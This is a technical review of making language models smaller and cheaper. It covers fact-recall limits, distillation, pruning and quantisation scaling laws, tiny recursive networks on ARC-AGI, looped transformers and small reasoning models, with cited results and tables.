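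| MMLU | exam questions | 30 | +0.58 points |
| Li's questions | recall of facts | 93 | +0.09 points |
| SimpleQA | recall of facts | 10 | +0.03 points |

At a given size, models gained about 24 points a year on difficult science questions and almost nothing on recall. In a slightly larger sample of 100 models, released between September 2023 and June 2026, the gain on Li's questions was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. If the densing law held for facts, the gain would have been 1.29 points a month. The interval allows for slow progress of up to 4 points a year, as much as a model would gain from having 1.8 times as many parameters.

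Benjamin and Lawrence reran an earlier version of Li's analysis for *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026), a LessWrong post. They found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and that an undocumented scoring rule had inflated small models' scores. Correcting both lowered Li's estimate of the size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the company has not disclosed, from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li has since revised the scoring and removed 89 questions, and now estimates 4.7 trillion, with a range of 1.5 to 15 trillion. The method is too crude to measure the size of a closed model. The flat trend over time still held in every check Benjamin and Lawrence made. They also call the densing law "very suspect", but point out that it was never meant to cover recall of rare facts, so Li's result does not refute it in general.

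A separate experiment supports the link between size and recall. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 16 dense models with 1 to 405 billion parameters for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and checked every title, author, year and journal against databases. On a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy rose by about 0.22 for each tenfold increase in size within the Llama family, and by similar amounts within Gemma and Mistral. It rose by only 0.08 for each tenfold increase in the number of publications on a topic. Reducing a model's size tenfold therefore lowers accuracy about as much as switching to a topic with several hundred times fewer publications.

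Smith and colleagues suggest that facts overlap inside a network because it has to represent far more of them than it has independent directions in its internal space. Retrieving one fact therefore picks up interference from the rest, and the fact becomes retrievable once its signal exceeds that interference. More parameters reduce the overlap, while more mentions in the training text strengthen the signal. Their data fit this explanation but do not prove it, and size and topic together explain only 60% of the variation between models of different families.

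A model can also fail to retrieve a fact it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes these failures from facts the model never stored. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while failures to retrieve stored facts became more common. Letting a model reason before it answers helps it retrieve stored facts but cannot make up for missing ones, so it helps large models most. In Li's tests of 30 models with and without such reasoning, it added 2.3 points on average and nothing on the most obscure questions.

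### What a smaller model loses first

As models shrink, they lose obscure facts first. On Li's easiest questions, such as the capital of Portugal, a tenfold cut in size lowers scores by about 7 points. The drop is 14 points at the next level, which includes the composer of the ballet *Giselle*, and 30 at the fourth, which includes the founding year of a Taiwanese teacher-training university. Part of this pattern comes from how Li designed the test, because the questions were sorted by which of six models of increasing size could answer them. But Smith and colleagues, who chose their topics without looking at any model's answers, also found that recall was worse for rarer topics.

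Small models lose details before names. For well-known institutions and places, the models in Li's study gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47%. Training text mentions a famous bridge's name far more often than its opening date.

Many small models also make up answers when they don't know a fact. When Google's smaller Gemma models missed one of Li's harder questions, they gave a wrong answer 89 to 97% of the time and almost never declined to answer. Developers can train a model to decline more often, but that lowers its score on tests like Li's, which count a refusal as a miss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21 points below its predecessor, and on one set of hard questions it declined 85% of the time, compared with 15% for the older model. Recall scores are therefore a fair way to compare model sizes only when the models guess about equally often.

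Reasoning, programming and following instructions hold up better in small models, in that newer training methods have restored much of the ability lost at smaller sizes. The evidence compares models of different years at equal size, so it does not show that a developer who shrinks today's model and changes nothing else will keep its reasoning ability. Some of the gain on science questions probably also comes from reasoning models, which use more inference compute.

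The storage limit matters least when the facts are already in the prompt, such as when a model summarises a contract or extracts figures from a report. For other questions, a developer can add retrieval, a search that finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Smith and colleagues cite earlier work in which models answered questions reliably from memory only when the subject was popular, and needed retrieval for the rest.

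## Shrinking a trained model by distillation, pruning and lower precision

A developer with a good large model can use three methods, often in combination, to make a model that takes less memory or computation to run. Distillation trains a small model on the large model's predictions. Pruning cuts parts out of the large model and retrains what remains. Quantisation keeps all the parameters but stores each one in fewer bits.

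### Distillation

Ordinary training uses only the token that actually came next. In distillation, the small model, called the student, learns to match all the probabilities that a trained model, the teacher, gives at each position. If the teacher gives token i the probability p_i and the student gives it q_i, the loss at that position is

−Σ p_i ln q_i.

If the teacher put all its probability on the actual next token, the distillation loss would be the same as the ordinary next-token loss. A real teacher spreads its probability over several tokens, and might continue "The vet examined the" with "dog" at 40%, "cat" at 30% and "horse" at 5%. The student learns from this one sentence how likely each word is, which it would otherwise have to infer from many sentences.

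Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They fitted the student's loss with

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c) · [1 + (L_T/(d·L₀))^(1/f)]^(−kf) · (A/N^a + B/D^b)^g.

L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the student's size and D is the number of tokens it trains on. L₀ is the loss the student would reach on D tokens without a teacher, fitted as 1.220 + (3355/N^0.408 + 18186/D^0.431)^0.452. The other constants are A = 2243, B = 24181, a = 0.321, b = 0.637, g = 0.764, c = 2.549, d = 1.315, f = 0.090 and k = 522.6. Everything added to L_T is the difference between the student's loss and the teacher's. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss.

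For a student with 1 billion parameters, the law gives these losses:

| Teacher's loss | Student's loss after 20 billion tokens | Student's loss after 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 2.37 | 2.16 |
| 2.4 | 2.42 | 2.40 |
| 2.2 | 2.32 | 2.22 |
| 2.0 | 2.28 | 2.15 |
| 1.8 | 2.26 | 2.18 |

After 20 billion tokens, a teacher with a loss of 2.0 lowers the student's loss by about 0.10. Ordinary training would need about 58 billion tokens to reach the same loss. After 500 billion tokens, the same teacher lowers the loss by only 0.01, which is within the law's typical error of up to 1%. Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary training always catches up if the student gets enough tokens, though larger students need more tokens before it does. Distillation therefore speeds up a small model's training but doesn't change the lowest loss a model of its size can reach.

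The last row shows the capacity gap, where a student trained on 500 billion tokens does worse with the strongest teacher than with no teacher. That teacher's loss of 1.8 is lower than any teacher's in the experiments, but Busbridge and colleagues also saw the reversal in training runs. As teachers improved, the mismatch between their probabilities and the student's grew and eventually outweighed the benefit of better targets. The cause is a difference in how well the two models can learn, and size is only one source of that difference.

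*Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem at the AI company Mistral. The company's 14-billion-parameter model scored higher when it was pretrained by distillation from Mistral Small 3.1, which has 24 billion parameters, than from the much stronger Mistral Medium 3. But in the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions, the stronger teacher was better.

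### The teacher's cost

The threefold saving in tokens leaves out the teacher's computation. A compute-optimal teacher with a loss of 2.0 has about 7.75 billion parameters. Running it takes 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, which adds 15.5 billion FLOP to the 6 billion needed to train the student. Over 20 billion tokens, distillation takes 4.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, even without counting the compute used to train the teacher, while ordinary training reaches the same loss with 3.5 × 10²⁰.

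A smaller teacher trained for longer is a better choice. With 2 billion parameters and 270 billion training tokens, it would have a loss of 2.1. Its student would reach a loss of 2.29 with 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 30% less than ordinary training needs. But training that teacher takes 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, 11 times as much as training the student the ordinary way. Busbridge and colleagues conclude that a developer who would have to train a teacher for a single student should train the student directly. Distillation can save compute if the teacher already exists, or if it will train many students or be used in its own right.

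A developer training several students can store the teacher's probabilities instead of recomputing them for each student. In one setup, the full list for one token takes about 129 kilobytes, or 260 petabytes for 2 trillion tokens. Storing only the 128 largest probabilities and giving the ordinary loss a weight of 30% raised the student's loss by no more than 0.01.

### Pruning

To prune a model, a developer first has to find the parts that matter least. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) ran 1,024 text samples through a model from the chip company NVIDIA. They scored its neurons, attention heads (the parallel attention operations within a layer) and embedding channels (the numbers that represent a token between layers) by the size of their outputs. They scored each layer by removing it and measuring how much worse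 the predictions became. They then deleted the lowest-scoring parts and retrained the rest, with the original model as the teacher.

NVIDIA used this method to cut Nemotron-4 15B to about half its size, then halved the result. The two smaller models are called Minitron. The last column shows an older NVIDIA model trained from scratch.

| | Nemotron-4 15B | Minitron 8B | Minitron 4B | Nemotron-3 8B |
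|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 15.6 billion | 8.3 billion | 4.2 billion | 8.5 billion |
| Training tokens | 8 trillion | 94 billion | 94 billion | 3.8 trillion |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 66.6 | 63.8 | 58.6 | 54.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 48.5 | 51.3 | 24.1 | 24.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 35.4 | 31.6 | 23.3 | 20.7 |

The first cut cost about 3 points on MMLU and nothing in mathematics. The second halved the mathematics score.

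Minitron 8B beat Nemotron-3 8B with a fortieth of the training tokens, but the comparison favors Minitron, which was pruned from a parent trained on 8 trillion tokens. Muralidharan and colleagues also ran a fairer test with equal compute for several 4-billion-parameter models. The one trained from scratch scored 24.4% on MMLU, no better than guessing among four answers. At this budget, pruning barely changed the score with ordinary retraining (24.6%), but a pruned model retrained with distillation scored 37.8%. Pruning first to 8 billion parameters and then to 4 billion raised this to 42.5%.

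For a family of three models, Muralidharan and colleagues report a 1.8-fold reduction in training compute. The reduction cannot be much larger, because the biggest model still needs its full training, which accounts for almost all of the remaining compute.

What a developer removes also matters. After brief retraining, a model with narrower layers had a loss of 2.05, while one with fewer layers had 2.16 despite being larger. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) reports the same ranking for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, cut to about 4 billion parameters. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) reports that distillation recovers much less of the lost accuracy when the cuts are concentrated on attention heads. Removing layers seems especially bad for reasoning. According to *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), the Llama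 model with half its layers kept only 49% of the original's GSM8K score and 34% of its score on a programming test, even after 94 billion tokens of distillation. That model's retraining differed from the original's in several ways, so pruning may not explain the whole drop.

### Pruning against training from scratch

A fair comparison between a pruned model and one trained from scratch has to count the training of the original model. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, trained a model with the Llama 3.1 8B architecture on 200 billion tokens, removed half of its parameters using various methods, and retrained each result on 50 billion tokens. They also trained models of the same shapes from scratch, either on the same 50 billion tokens or on all 250 billion. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks for four of their methods. The unpruned model scored 68.6%.

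| What the method removes | Pruned and retrained | From scratch, 50 billion tokens | From scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers (Minitron) | 64.4 | 60.7 | 66.2 |
| Width (Minitron) | 66.3 | 59.9 | 67.5 |
| Width (FLAP) | 66.5 | 57.7 | 65.1 |
| Individual weights (Wanda) | 68.1 | 61.6 | 67.2 |

Every pruned model beat its counterpart trained from scratch on 50 billion tokens. When the counterparts were trained on 250 billion tokens, the pruned models did better in two comparisons and worse in two, always by less than 2 points. Training the smaller model from scratch on 250 billion tokens also takes about 38% less compute than training the large one, pruning it and retraining. As with distillation, pruning saves compute only if the large model already exists.

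Xu and colleagues conclude that only fine-grained pruning, which sets individual weights to zero, preserves knowledge that extra training cannot replace. The evidence for this is thin, since FLAP, which removes whole channels, kept a larger lead than the fine-grained method Wanda. Fine-grained pruning also doesn't make the model run faster on most chips, because they multiply by the zeros anyway. Removing half the layers made training 1.9 times faster, and narrowing the layers made it 1.4 times faster.

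The advantage of pruning over training from scratch shrinks as retraining continues. With half their layers removed, pruned models led those trained from scratch on the same number of tokens by 10.9 points after 10 billion tokens, 3.7 after 50 billion and 0.8 after 500 billion. Larger cuts also reduced the lead. At a cut of 81%, removing layers gave no lead, though narrowing them still gave 5 points. Retraining is essential, since without it Llama 3.1 8B fell from 74.0% to 35.4% when it lost half its layers and to 37.9% when it lost half its width.

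### Storing parameters in fewer bits

Developers usually train and store parameters as 16-bit numbers. Quantisation rounds them to a coarser grid. With 4 bits there are 16 possible values, for example the integers from −8 to 7, and a group of perhaps 128 parameters shares a scale. If the scale is 0.1, a parameter of 0.234 is divided by 0.1 and stored as 2, which the chip converts back to 0.2. A 16-bit scale for every 128 parameters adds an eighth of a bit to each, so the parameters take up 3.9 times less memory instead of 4. Better methods choose the rounding to keep each layer's output close to the original on sample text. Quantisation also speeds up text generation because the chip spends less time waiting for parameters to arrive from memory.

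Eight bits cost almost nothing in quality, according to earlier work that *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) cites. At 4 bits and below, the loss becomes noticeable. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, measured it in models of 30 to 220 million parameters trained on up to 26 billion tokens. They found that rounding a trained model to P bits raises its loss by

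δ = C · (D^x/N^y) · e^(−P/z),

where C, x, y and z are fitted constants. Each bit removed multiplies the damage by the same factor. Because x and y are similar, the damage depends mainly on the number of training tokens per parameter. Overtrained models therefore suffer more, possibly because they pack more information into each parameter. Beyond some point, further training raises δ by more than it lowers the loss before rounding, and the quantised model gets worse.

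*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) casts doubt on how much of this is due to the number of tokens. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues quantised hundreds of versions of open models, saved at different stages of training, with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. In the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, the damage from rounding rose early, hardly changed over trillions of tokens, then rose sharply at the end, when the developers reduced the learning rate (the size of each training step). Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues then repeated the experiment of Kumar and colleagues with a learning rate that stayed constant for most of the run. The damage grew more slowly with training data in a 70-million-parameter model and did not grow at all in a 160-million-parameter one.

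The number of training tokens may still matter. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* studies models trained with 4-bit rounding in place so that they can adapt to it, and reports that the damage grows with more tokens and shrinks with more parameters. The developer of an overtrained model should measure the damage on the finished model, since neither formula reliably predicts it.

### Training in 4 bits and ternary models

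Rounding a finished model saves nothing in training. To save training compute, the chip has to do its multiplications in low precision, which means rounding the intermediate results as well as the parameters. Kumar and colleagues modelled this as a loss of effective size:

N_eff = N(1 − e^(−P/z))³,

with one factor each for the parameters, the intermediate results and the values that attention keeps from earlier tokens. If cost is proportional to N × D × P, the formula puts the best precision at 7 to 8 bits for any budget. They warned that going below 4 bits would require models more than four times larger.

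That forecast was based on small models and simple rounding to whole numbers, and it has turned out too pessimistic about 4 bits. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports that the formula fits poorly for floating-point numbers, which developers normally use for training. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format from NVIDIA. Its loss and benchmark scores stayed close to those of an 8-bit version. The recipe keeps some layers at higher precision and rounds some values up or down at random, so that the errors average out. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues compared several such recipes on an 8-billion-parameter dense model and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, using up to 1 trillion tokens.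 To their knowledge, their final recipe comes closer to 16-bit training than any earlier 4-bit result at that scale. The high-precision layers and converting between formats keep the speed-up below fourfold.

Ternary models go further and restrict each weight to −1, 0 or 1, which takes 1.58 bits. *TernaryLM* (2026) reports a perplexity of 58.4 (a loss of 4.07) for a ternary model with 132 million parameters, compared with 28.3 (a loss of 3.34) for the same model at full precision. Both models saw only 12.9 million tokens, about a tenth of a token per parameter, so the gap is weak evidence about models trained on a normal amount of data. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) fits a scaling law to very low-bit models of 0.8 to 3.9 billion parameters. As in the formula of Kumar and colleagues, removing bits acts like removing parameters, and each extra bit helps less than the one before.

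*Ternix* (2026) combines ternary values with distillation. It replaces a trained model's parameters with ternary ones, in groups of 64 that share a scale, and then trains the model further. With an 8-bit scale per group, each parameter takes about 1.7 bits, roughly a ninth of the original 16. The training runs at 16 bits, so the saving comes only when the model is in use.

### Cutting memory sixteenfold

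Mistral's models show what all three methods can do together. Liu and colleagues pruned the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.1 to 14 billion parameters and retrained it by distillation, then repeated the process to get models with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters. The memory figures below are calculated from the rounded parameter counts, and the scores are from before any quantisation.

| | Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | Ministral 3 8B | Ministral 3 3B |
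|---|---|---|---|
| Memory at 16 bits | 48 GB | 16 GB | 6 GB |
| Memory at 8 bits | 24 GB | 8 GB | 3 GB |
| Memory at 4 bits | 12 GB | 4 GB | 1.5 GB |
| MMLU | 81.0 | 76.1 | 70.7 |
| TriviaQA (recall of facts) | 79.3 | 68.1 | 59.2 |
| MBPP (programming) | 71.6 | 70.0 | 63.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 55.8 | 62.6 | 60.1 |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 51.3 | 35.7 | 23.3 |

Going from the original at 16 bits to the smallest model at 8 bits cuts memory from 48 to 3 gigabytes, a factor of 16. Pruning and distillation account for a factor of 8, and they lower measured scores by 10 points on MMLU, 9 in programming, 20 in recall of facts and 28 on mathematics with images. Quantisation provides the remaining factor of 2 and should reduce performance only a little further, though these scores do not test it. The large drop in recall is expected, given the limit on how many facts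 a model can store. Liu and colleagues found that a teacher already trained to follow instructions makes its students much better at mathematics. The original in the table had no such training, so the higher MATH scores are not evidence that shrinking helps.

Another option is the 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, which takes 4 gigabytes, a twelvefold cut. It starts from higher scores, but rounding to 4 bits is riskier.

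Liu and colleagues trained these models on 1 to 3 trillion tokens, while the competing Qwen 3 models were trained on 36 trillion. The saving in compute is proportionally smaller, because the teacher also has to process each token. For the 3-billion-parameter student, the 24-billion-parameter teacher accounts for about 73% of the compute per token, so each token takes 3.7 times as much compute as in ordinary training.

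A given degree of compression saves the same fraction of memory at any model size, but its effect on quality may vary with size. The evidence on pruning comes mostly from originals of 8 to 24 billion parameters, which are too few and differ too much in data and retraining to show a trend. Quantisation harms larger models less if the amount of training data is fixed. If data grows in proportion to model size, the formula of Kumar and colleagues predicts a roughly constant rise in loss, which offsets a larger multiple of training compute in a larger model. With the constants of Hoffmann and colleagues, a rise of 0.02 cancels the benefit of 1.3 times the training compute at 10²² FLOP and 3 times at 10²⁶ FLOP.

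## Using more computation per answer: tiny recursive networks and small reasoning models

Distillation, pruning and quantisation make a model cheaper to run. A developer can also start with a small network and have it compute more. An ordinary transformer uses each parameter once per token, so a smaller one also needs less compute. Feeding a network's output back into it and running it again increases compute without adding parameters. A small language model can also use more compute by writing a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Both approaches save memory but use more inference compute, so a model that matches the performance of one 100 times its size may cost much more than a hundredth as much to run.

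### How the Tiny Recursive Model works

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a network with two layers and 7 million parameters. It solves grid puzzles such as Sudokus, mazes and the tasks in ARC-AGI. Each ARC-AGI task gives a few example pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. TRM works with three arrays of numbers: x encodes the puzzle, y encodes the current answer, and z is a hidden state that holds intermediate results. With f standing for the network, the procedure is:

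1. Update the hidden state six times with z ← f(x + y + z).
2. Update the answer once with y ← f(y + z).
3. Do steps 1 and 2 twice more, which makes 21 passes through f in all.
4. Convert y into a grid and estimate the probability that the grid is correct.
5. Return to step 1 with the current y and z, for up to 16 rounds.

The same network makes both kinds of update, and it makes the first kind only when its input includes x. One round uses 42 layers of computation, so 16 rounds use 672.

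During training, the program compares the answer with the solution after every round and adjusts the parameters, so the network learns to improve whatever answer it already has. Once the estimated probability that the answer is correct exceeds one half, training moves on to another puzzle. At test time the network runs all 16 rounds.

TRM is a simpler version of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the Singapore lab Sapient published in June 2025. HRM has 27 million parameters in two four-layer networks, one of which updates more often than the other. Jolicoeur-Martineau compares TRM and HRM with an ordinary network that answers in one pass and with language models of the time. The scores are percentages of puzzles solved.

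| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, one pass | 27 million | 0 | 0 | 21.0 | 0 |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM | 7 million | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| TRM without attention | 5 or 19 million | 87.4 | 0 | 29.6 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 0 | 0 | 15.8 | 1.3 |
| o3-mini-high | undisclosed | 0 | 0 | 34.5 | 3.0 |

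The often-quoted scores of 87% on Sudoku and 45% on ARC-AGI-1 come from different networks. The Sudoku score comes from a version without attention, which solved no mazes.

Leading language models now score far higher than TRM on ARC-AGI. As of November 2026, the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs ARC-AGI, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, with 27 billion parameters, reached 87.5% and 42.4% in August. The leaderboard doesn't cover Sudoku-Extreme or Maze-Hard, so the zeros in the table apply only to the 2025 models.

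TRM also does a lot of computation for its size. It makes 336 passes through the network for each prediction, which takes about 4.2 × 10¹² FLOP on a grid of 30 by 30 cells, at 2 FLOP per parameter per cell. For ARC-AGI, TRM makes a prediction for each of 1,000 altered copies of the puzzle and takes the most common answer, which brings the total to about 4.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. A language model with 7 billion parameters could generate about 300,000 tokens with the same compute.

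### Where the accuracy comes from

Sapient credited HRM's results to its brain-inspired hierarchy of a slow and a fast network. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* evaluated HRM on hidden tasks, where it scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 (compared with 41% on the public tasks) and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. It also tested Sapient's explanation by changing one part of the system at a time. An ordinary transformer of the same size, trained the same way, came within about 5 points of HRM without any tuning, so the hierarchy contributed little.

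The repeated rounds contributed much more. Going from one round to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. But most of this benefit came from training. When run for a single round, a model trained with up to 16 rounds scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with only one, and additional rounds at test time had less effect. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, a 2025 analysis of TRM, also found that the network reaches most of its accuracy at the first recursion step. Refinement seems to help mainly by improving the training of a small network, and only partly by using more compute on each answer.

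TRM's small size also helped because data was scarce. Sudoku-Extreme has only 1,000 training puzzles, although the training program shuffles each one in 1,000 ways. When Jolicoeur-Martineau doubled the layers and halved the hidden-state updates, which kept compute roughly the same, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 79.5%. The likely reason is overfitting, where a larger network learns the training puzzles too closely, though Jolicoeur-Martineau has no theory to confirm this. Keeping a network small to prevent overfitting is far less necessary for a language model trained on trillions of tokens.

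### Why the comparison with language models is unequal

A language model reads an ARC task's examples in its prompt and answers without changing its parameters. HRM and TRM instead train on the example pairs of the same tasks they are later tested on. This is legitimate because the test answers stay hidden, but the models need more training for each new task. When ARC Prize trained HRM on only the 400 evaluation tasks, without the 560 other tasks normally in its training set, HRM still scored 31%, so most of its ability came from learning those particular tasks.

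Both models also learn from altered copies of each puzzle, made by rotating or reflecting the grid or swapping colours. Sapient used 1,000 copies per task, though ARC Prize found that 300 worked almost as well. Voting over 1,000 copies at test time adds about 11 points to TRM's score on ARC-AGI-1, according to *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*.

HRM receives one input grid and an identifier for the puzzle. The input doesn't include the task's examples, so HRM has to learn during training which rule goes with which identifier. TRM works the same way, and it solves nothing if the identifier is blank or wrong.

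These identifiers take up a lot of memory. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) describes TRM as having 7 million parameters "plus task embeddings", the learned numbers that represent the identifiers. Every altered copy of a puzzle has its own embedding of 512 numbers, so 960 tasks with 1,000 copies each require up to 490 million learned numbers, 70 times as many as the network itself has.

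### Recursion in language models

TRM processes a whole grid at once and can revise any cell, while a language model has to predict each token from the earlier ones. *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models* (Rauba, Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2026) adapted TRM to predict one token at a time and tested it on short strings of characters. Every model used the same compute, 12 passes through a transformer block. The ordinary transformer had 12 different blocks, while another model repeated a single block 12 times.

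| Characters correct | Addition | Copying | Reversing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| One block repeated | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Adapted TRM | 12% | 11% | 10% |

This is a poor result for TRM but only weak evidence about larger models, because a network that can't learn to copy ten characters has probably failed to train properly. Training lasted at most 5,000 steps, and Rauba and colleagues found that how learning progressed depended heavily on the settings.

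Simple repetition has worked better. A looped transformer runs a group of its layers several times before it predicts the next token. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 models with one to eight repetitions, at budgets of up to 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. They replaced N in the scaling law with an effective size,

N_eff = N_once + r^0.46 · N_rec,

where N_rec is the number of parameters in the repeated layers, N_once is the number in the rest, and r is the number of repetitions. With an exponent of 1, repeating a layer would be as good as adding a new one. With 0.46, four repetitions make the repeated layers worth 1.9 times their actual size, at four times the compute. A looped model with 410 million parameters performed like an ordinary one with 580 million, but cost as much to train as one with a billion.

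Looping therefore saves parameters but makes training compute less effective, as measured by loss. Models with four repetitions had a loss 0.05 to 0.08 higher than ordinary models trained with the same compute. The gap was 0.061 in a test at about 20 times the largest budget used for the fit, so the penalty showed no sign of disappearing with scale.

The benefit also levels off as repetitions increase. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi, 2026) fitted formulas for effective size to models with up to eight repetitions, then used them to predict the loss at 16. A formula with a ceiling had a typical error of 0.009, compared with 0.031 for a power law like the one above, which predicted too low a loss.

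Looped models compare better with ordinary models on reasoning benchmarks than on loss. Chen and colleagues trained a looped mixture-of-experts model with 1.3 billion parameters, using on the order of trillions of tokens. It matched an ordinary mixture-of-experts model with 2.9 billion parameters on reasoning for the same training compute, but needed more compute to run.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest published test, a pair of looped models called Ouro from ByteDance and several universities. Both models run all their layers four times. The second row of the table gives the size of an ordinary model that would need about the same compute per token.

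| | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 7.7 trillion | 36 trillion | 7.7 trillion | 36 trillion |
| Equivalent size by compute | 5.6 billion | 4 billion | 10.4 billion | 8 billion |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 78.9 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 82.4 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 |
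| HumanEval (programming) | 74.4 | 77.4 | 78.7 | 84.8 |

The Ouro models perform nearly as well as ordinary models about three times their size, but they use more compute per token. Much of their large lead in competition mathematics may come from training data, because the last stage of pretraining included many questions with worked solutions. Looping did not increase the models' capacity to store facts, which stayed at about 2 bits per parameter.

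Ouro performs worse when it runs more loops than it was trained with. The smaller model's MMLU score rose from 41% with one loop to 67% with four, then fell to 64% with eight. On olympiad problems, a reasoning-tuned version of the larger model dropped from 76% with four loops to 39% with eight.

### Pathway's BDH-CQ

In August 2026 the AI company Pathway (2026) announced BDH-CQ, a 150-million-parameter recurrent model that scored 29.5% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks at a computed cost of $0.0007 per task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on its low setting, scored 34.2% at about eleven times the cost, according to Pathway.

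The underlying paper, *BDH-CQ* by Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), supports part of the claim. Unlike TRM, the model takes a task's examples as input when solving it. It uses no puzzle identifiers, does not train on the evaluation tasks and keeps its parameters fixed, which removes the main objections to comparing it with language models. Its score also rose with more internal computation, from 21% to 27% to 29.5% across three levels of effort.

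The cost is less certain. The headline figure assumes that each task takes 0.85 seconds on a chip that rents for $3 an hour. Elsewhere, the paper reports nearly four times that cost, $0.00265 per task, for a run with the same score. At that cost, BDH-CQ would be about 3 times cheaper than Luna instead of 11. Both ratios also compare Pathway's hardware cost with OpenAI's selling price. Luna can also score far higher than it does at its low setting, as ARC Prize lists the July version at up to 90.7%.

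Outsiders can't easily check the method, because Pathway keeps the exact design and training recipe secret. The researchers who audited the score are co-authors of the paper, and Łukasz Kaiser, who also replicated the score, is among the company's investors and advisors. The score is still credible. Engdahl and colleagues also write that the design follows transformer-like scaling laws from 1 billion to 600 billion parameters, but they give no data for this.

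### Small models that write more

Language models can use extra compute without any change in design, by writing longer reasoning or making several attempts. In 2024, Snell, Lee and colleagues showed that, with total compute held equal, a small model with extra inference compute beat one about 14 times larger on problems the small model could already solve some of the time. On the hardest problems, the larger model was the better use of compute.

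Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters answers in 1,000 tokens, and one with 7 billion needs 10,000. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, both use 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so the small model saves no compute, though it needs only 14 gigabytes of memory instead of 140. In general, a model k times smaller loses its compute advantage once it writes k times as many tokens.

Processing the prompt shifts this break-even point in the small model's favour, because the small model uses less computation per token. With a prompt of 5,000 tokens, the totals for prompt and answer are 8.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for the large model and 2.1 × 10¹⁴ for the small one. Attention shifts the break-even point back towards the large model, because each new token has to be compared with all the earlier ones and the small model's answer is longer. In a typical 7-billion-parameter network, with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, attention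 adds about 19% to the computation for a 10,000-token answer. For a 100,000-token answer, it nearly triples the computation.

Zhu and colleagues show how much repeated attempts can help. They tested reasoning models on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, and counted a problem as solved in ten attempts if at least one was correct.

| | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, ten attempts | AIME 2025, one attempt | AIME 2025, ten attempts |
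|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill 1.5B | 29.6 | 66.7 | 23.0 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek-Distill 7B | 57.3 | 83.3 | 36.0 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 32.0 | 55.6 | 22.0 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 73.0 | 86.7 | 66.7 | 81.3 |

With ten attempts, the small DeepSeek model beat a single attempt by the larger one in both years, using twice as much compute if their answers are about equally long. The small Qwen3 model, also using twice the compute, stayed well behind a single attempt by the larger one. Each year has only 30 problems, so differences of a few points mean little.

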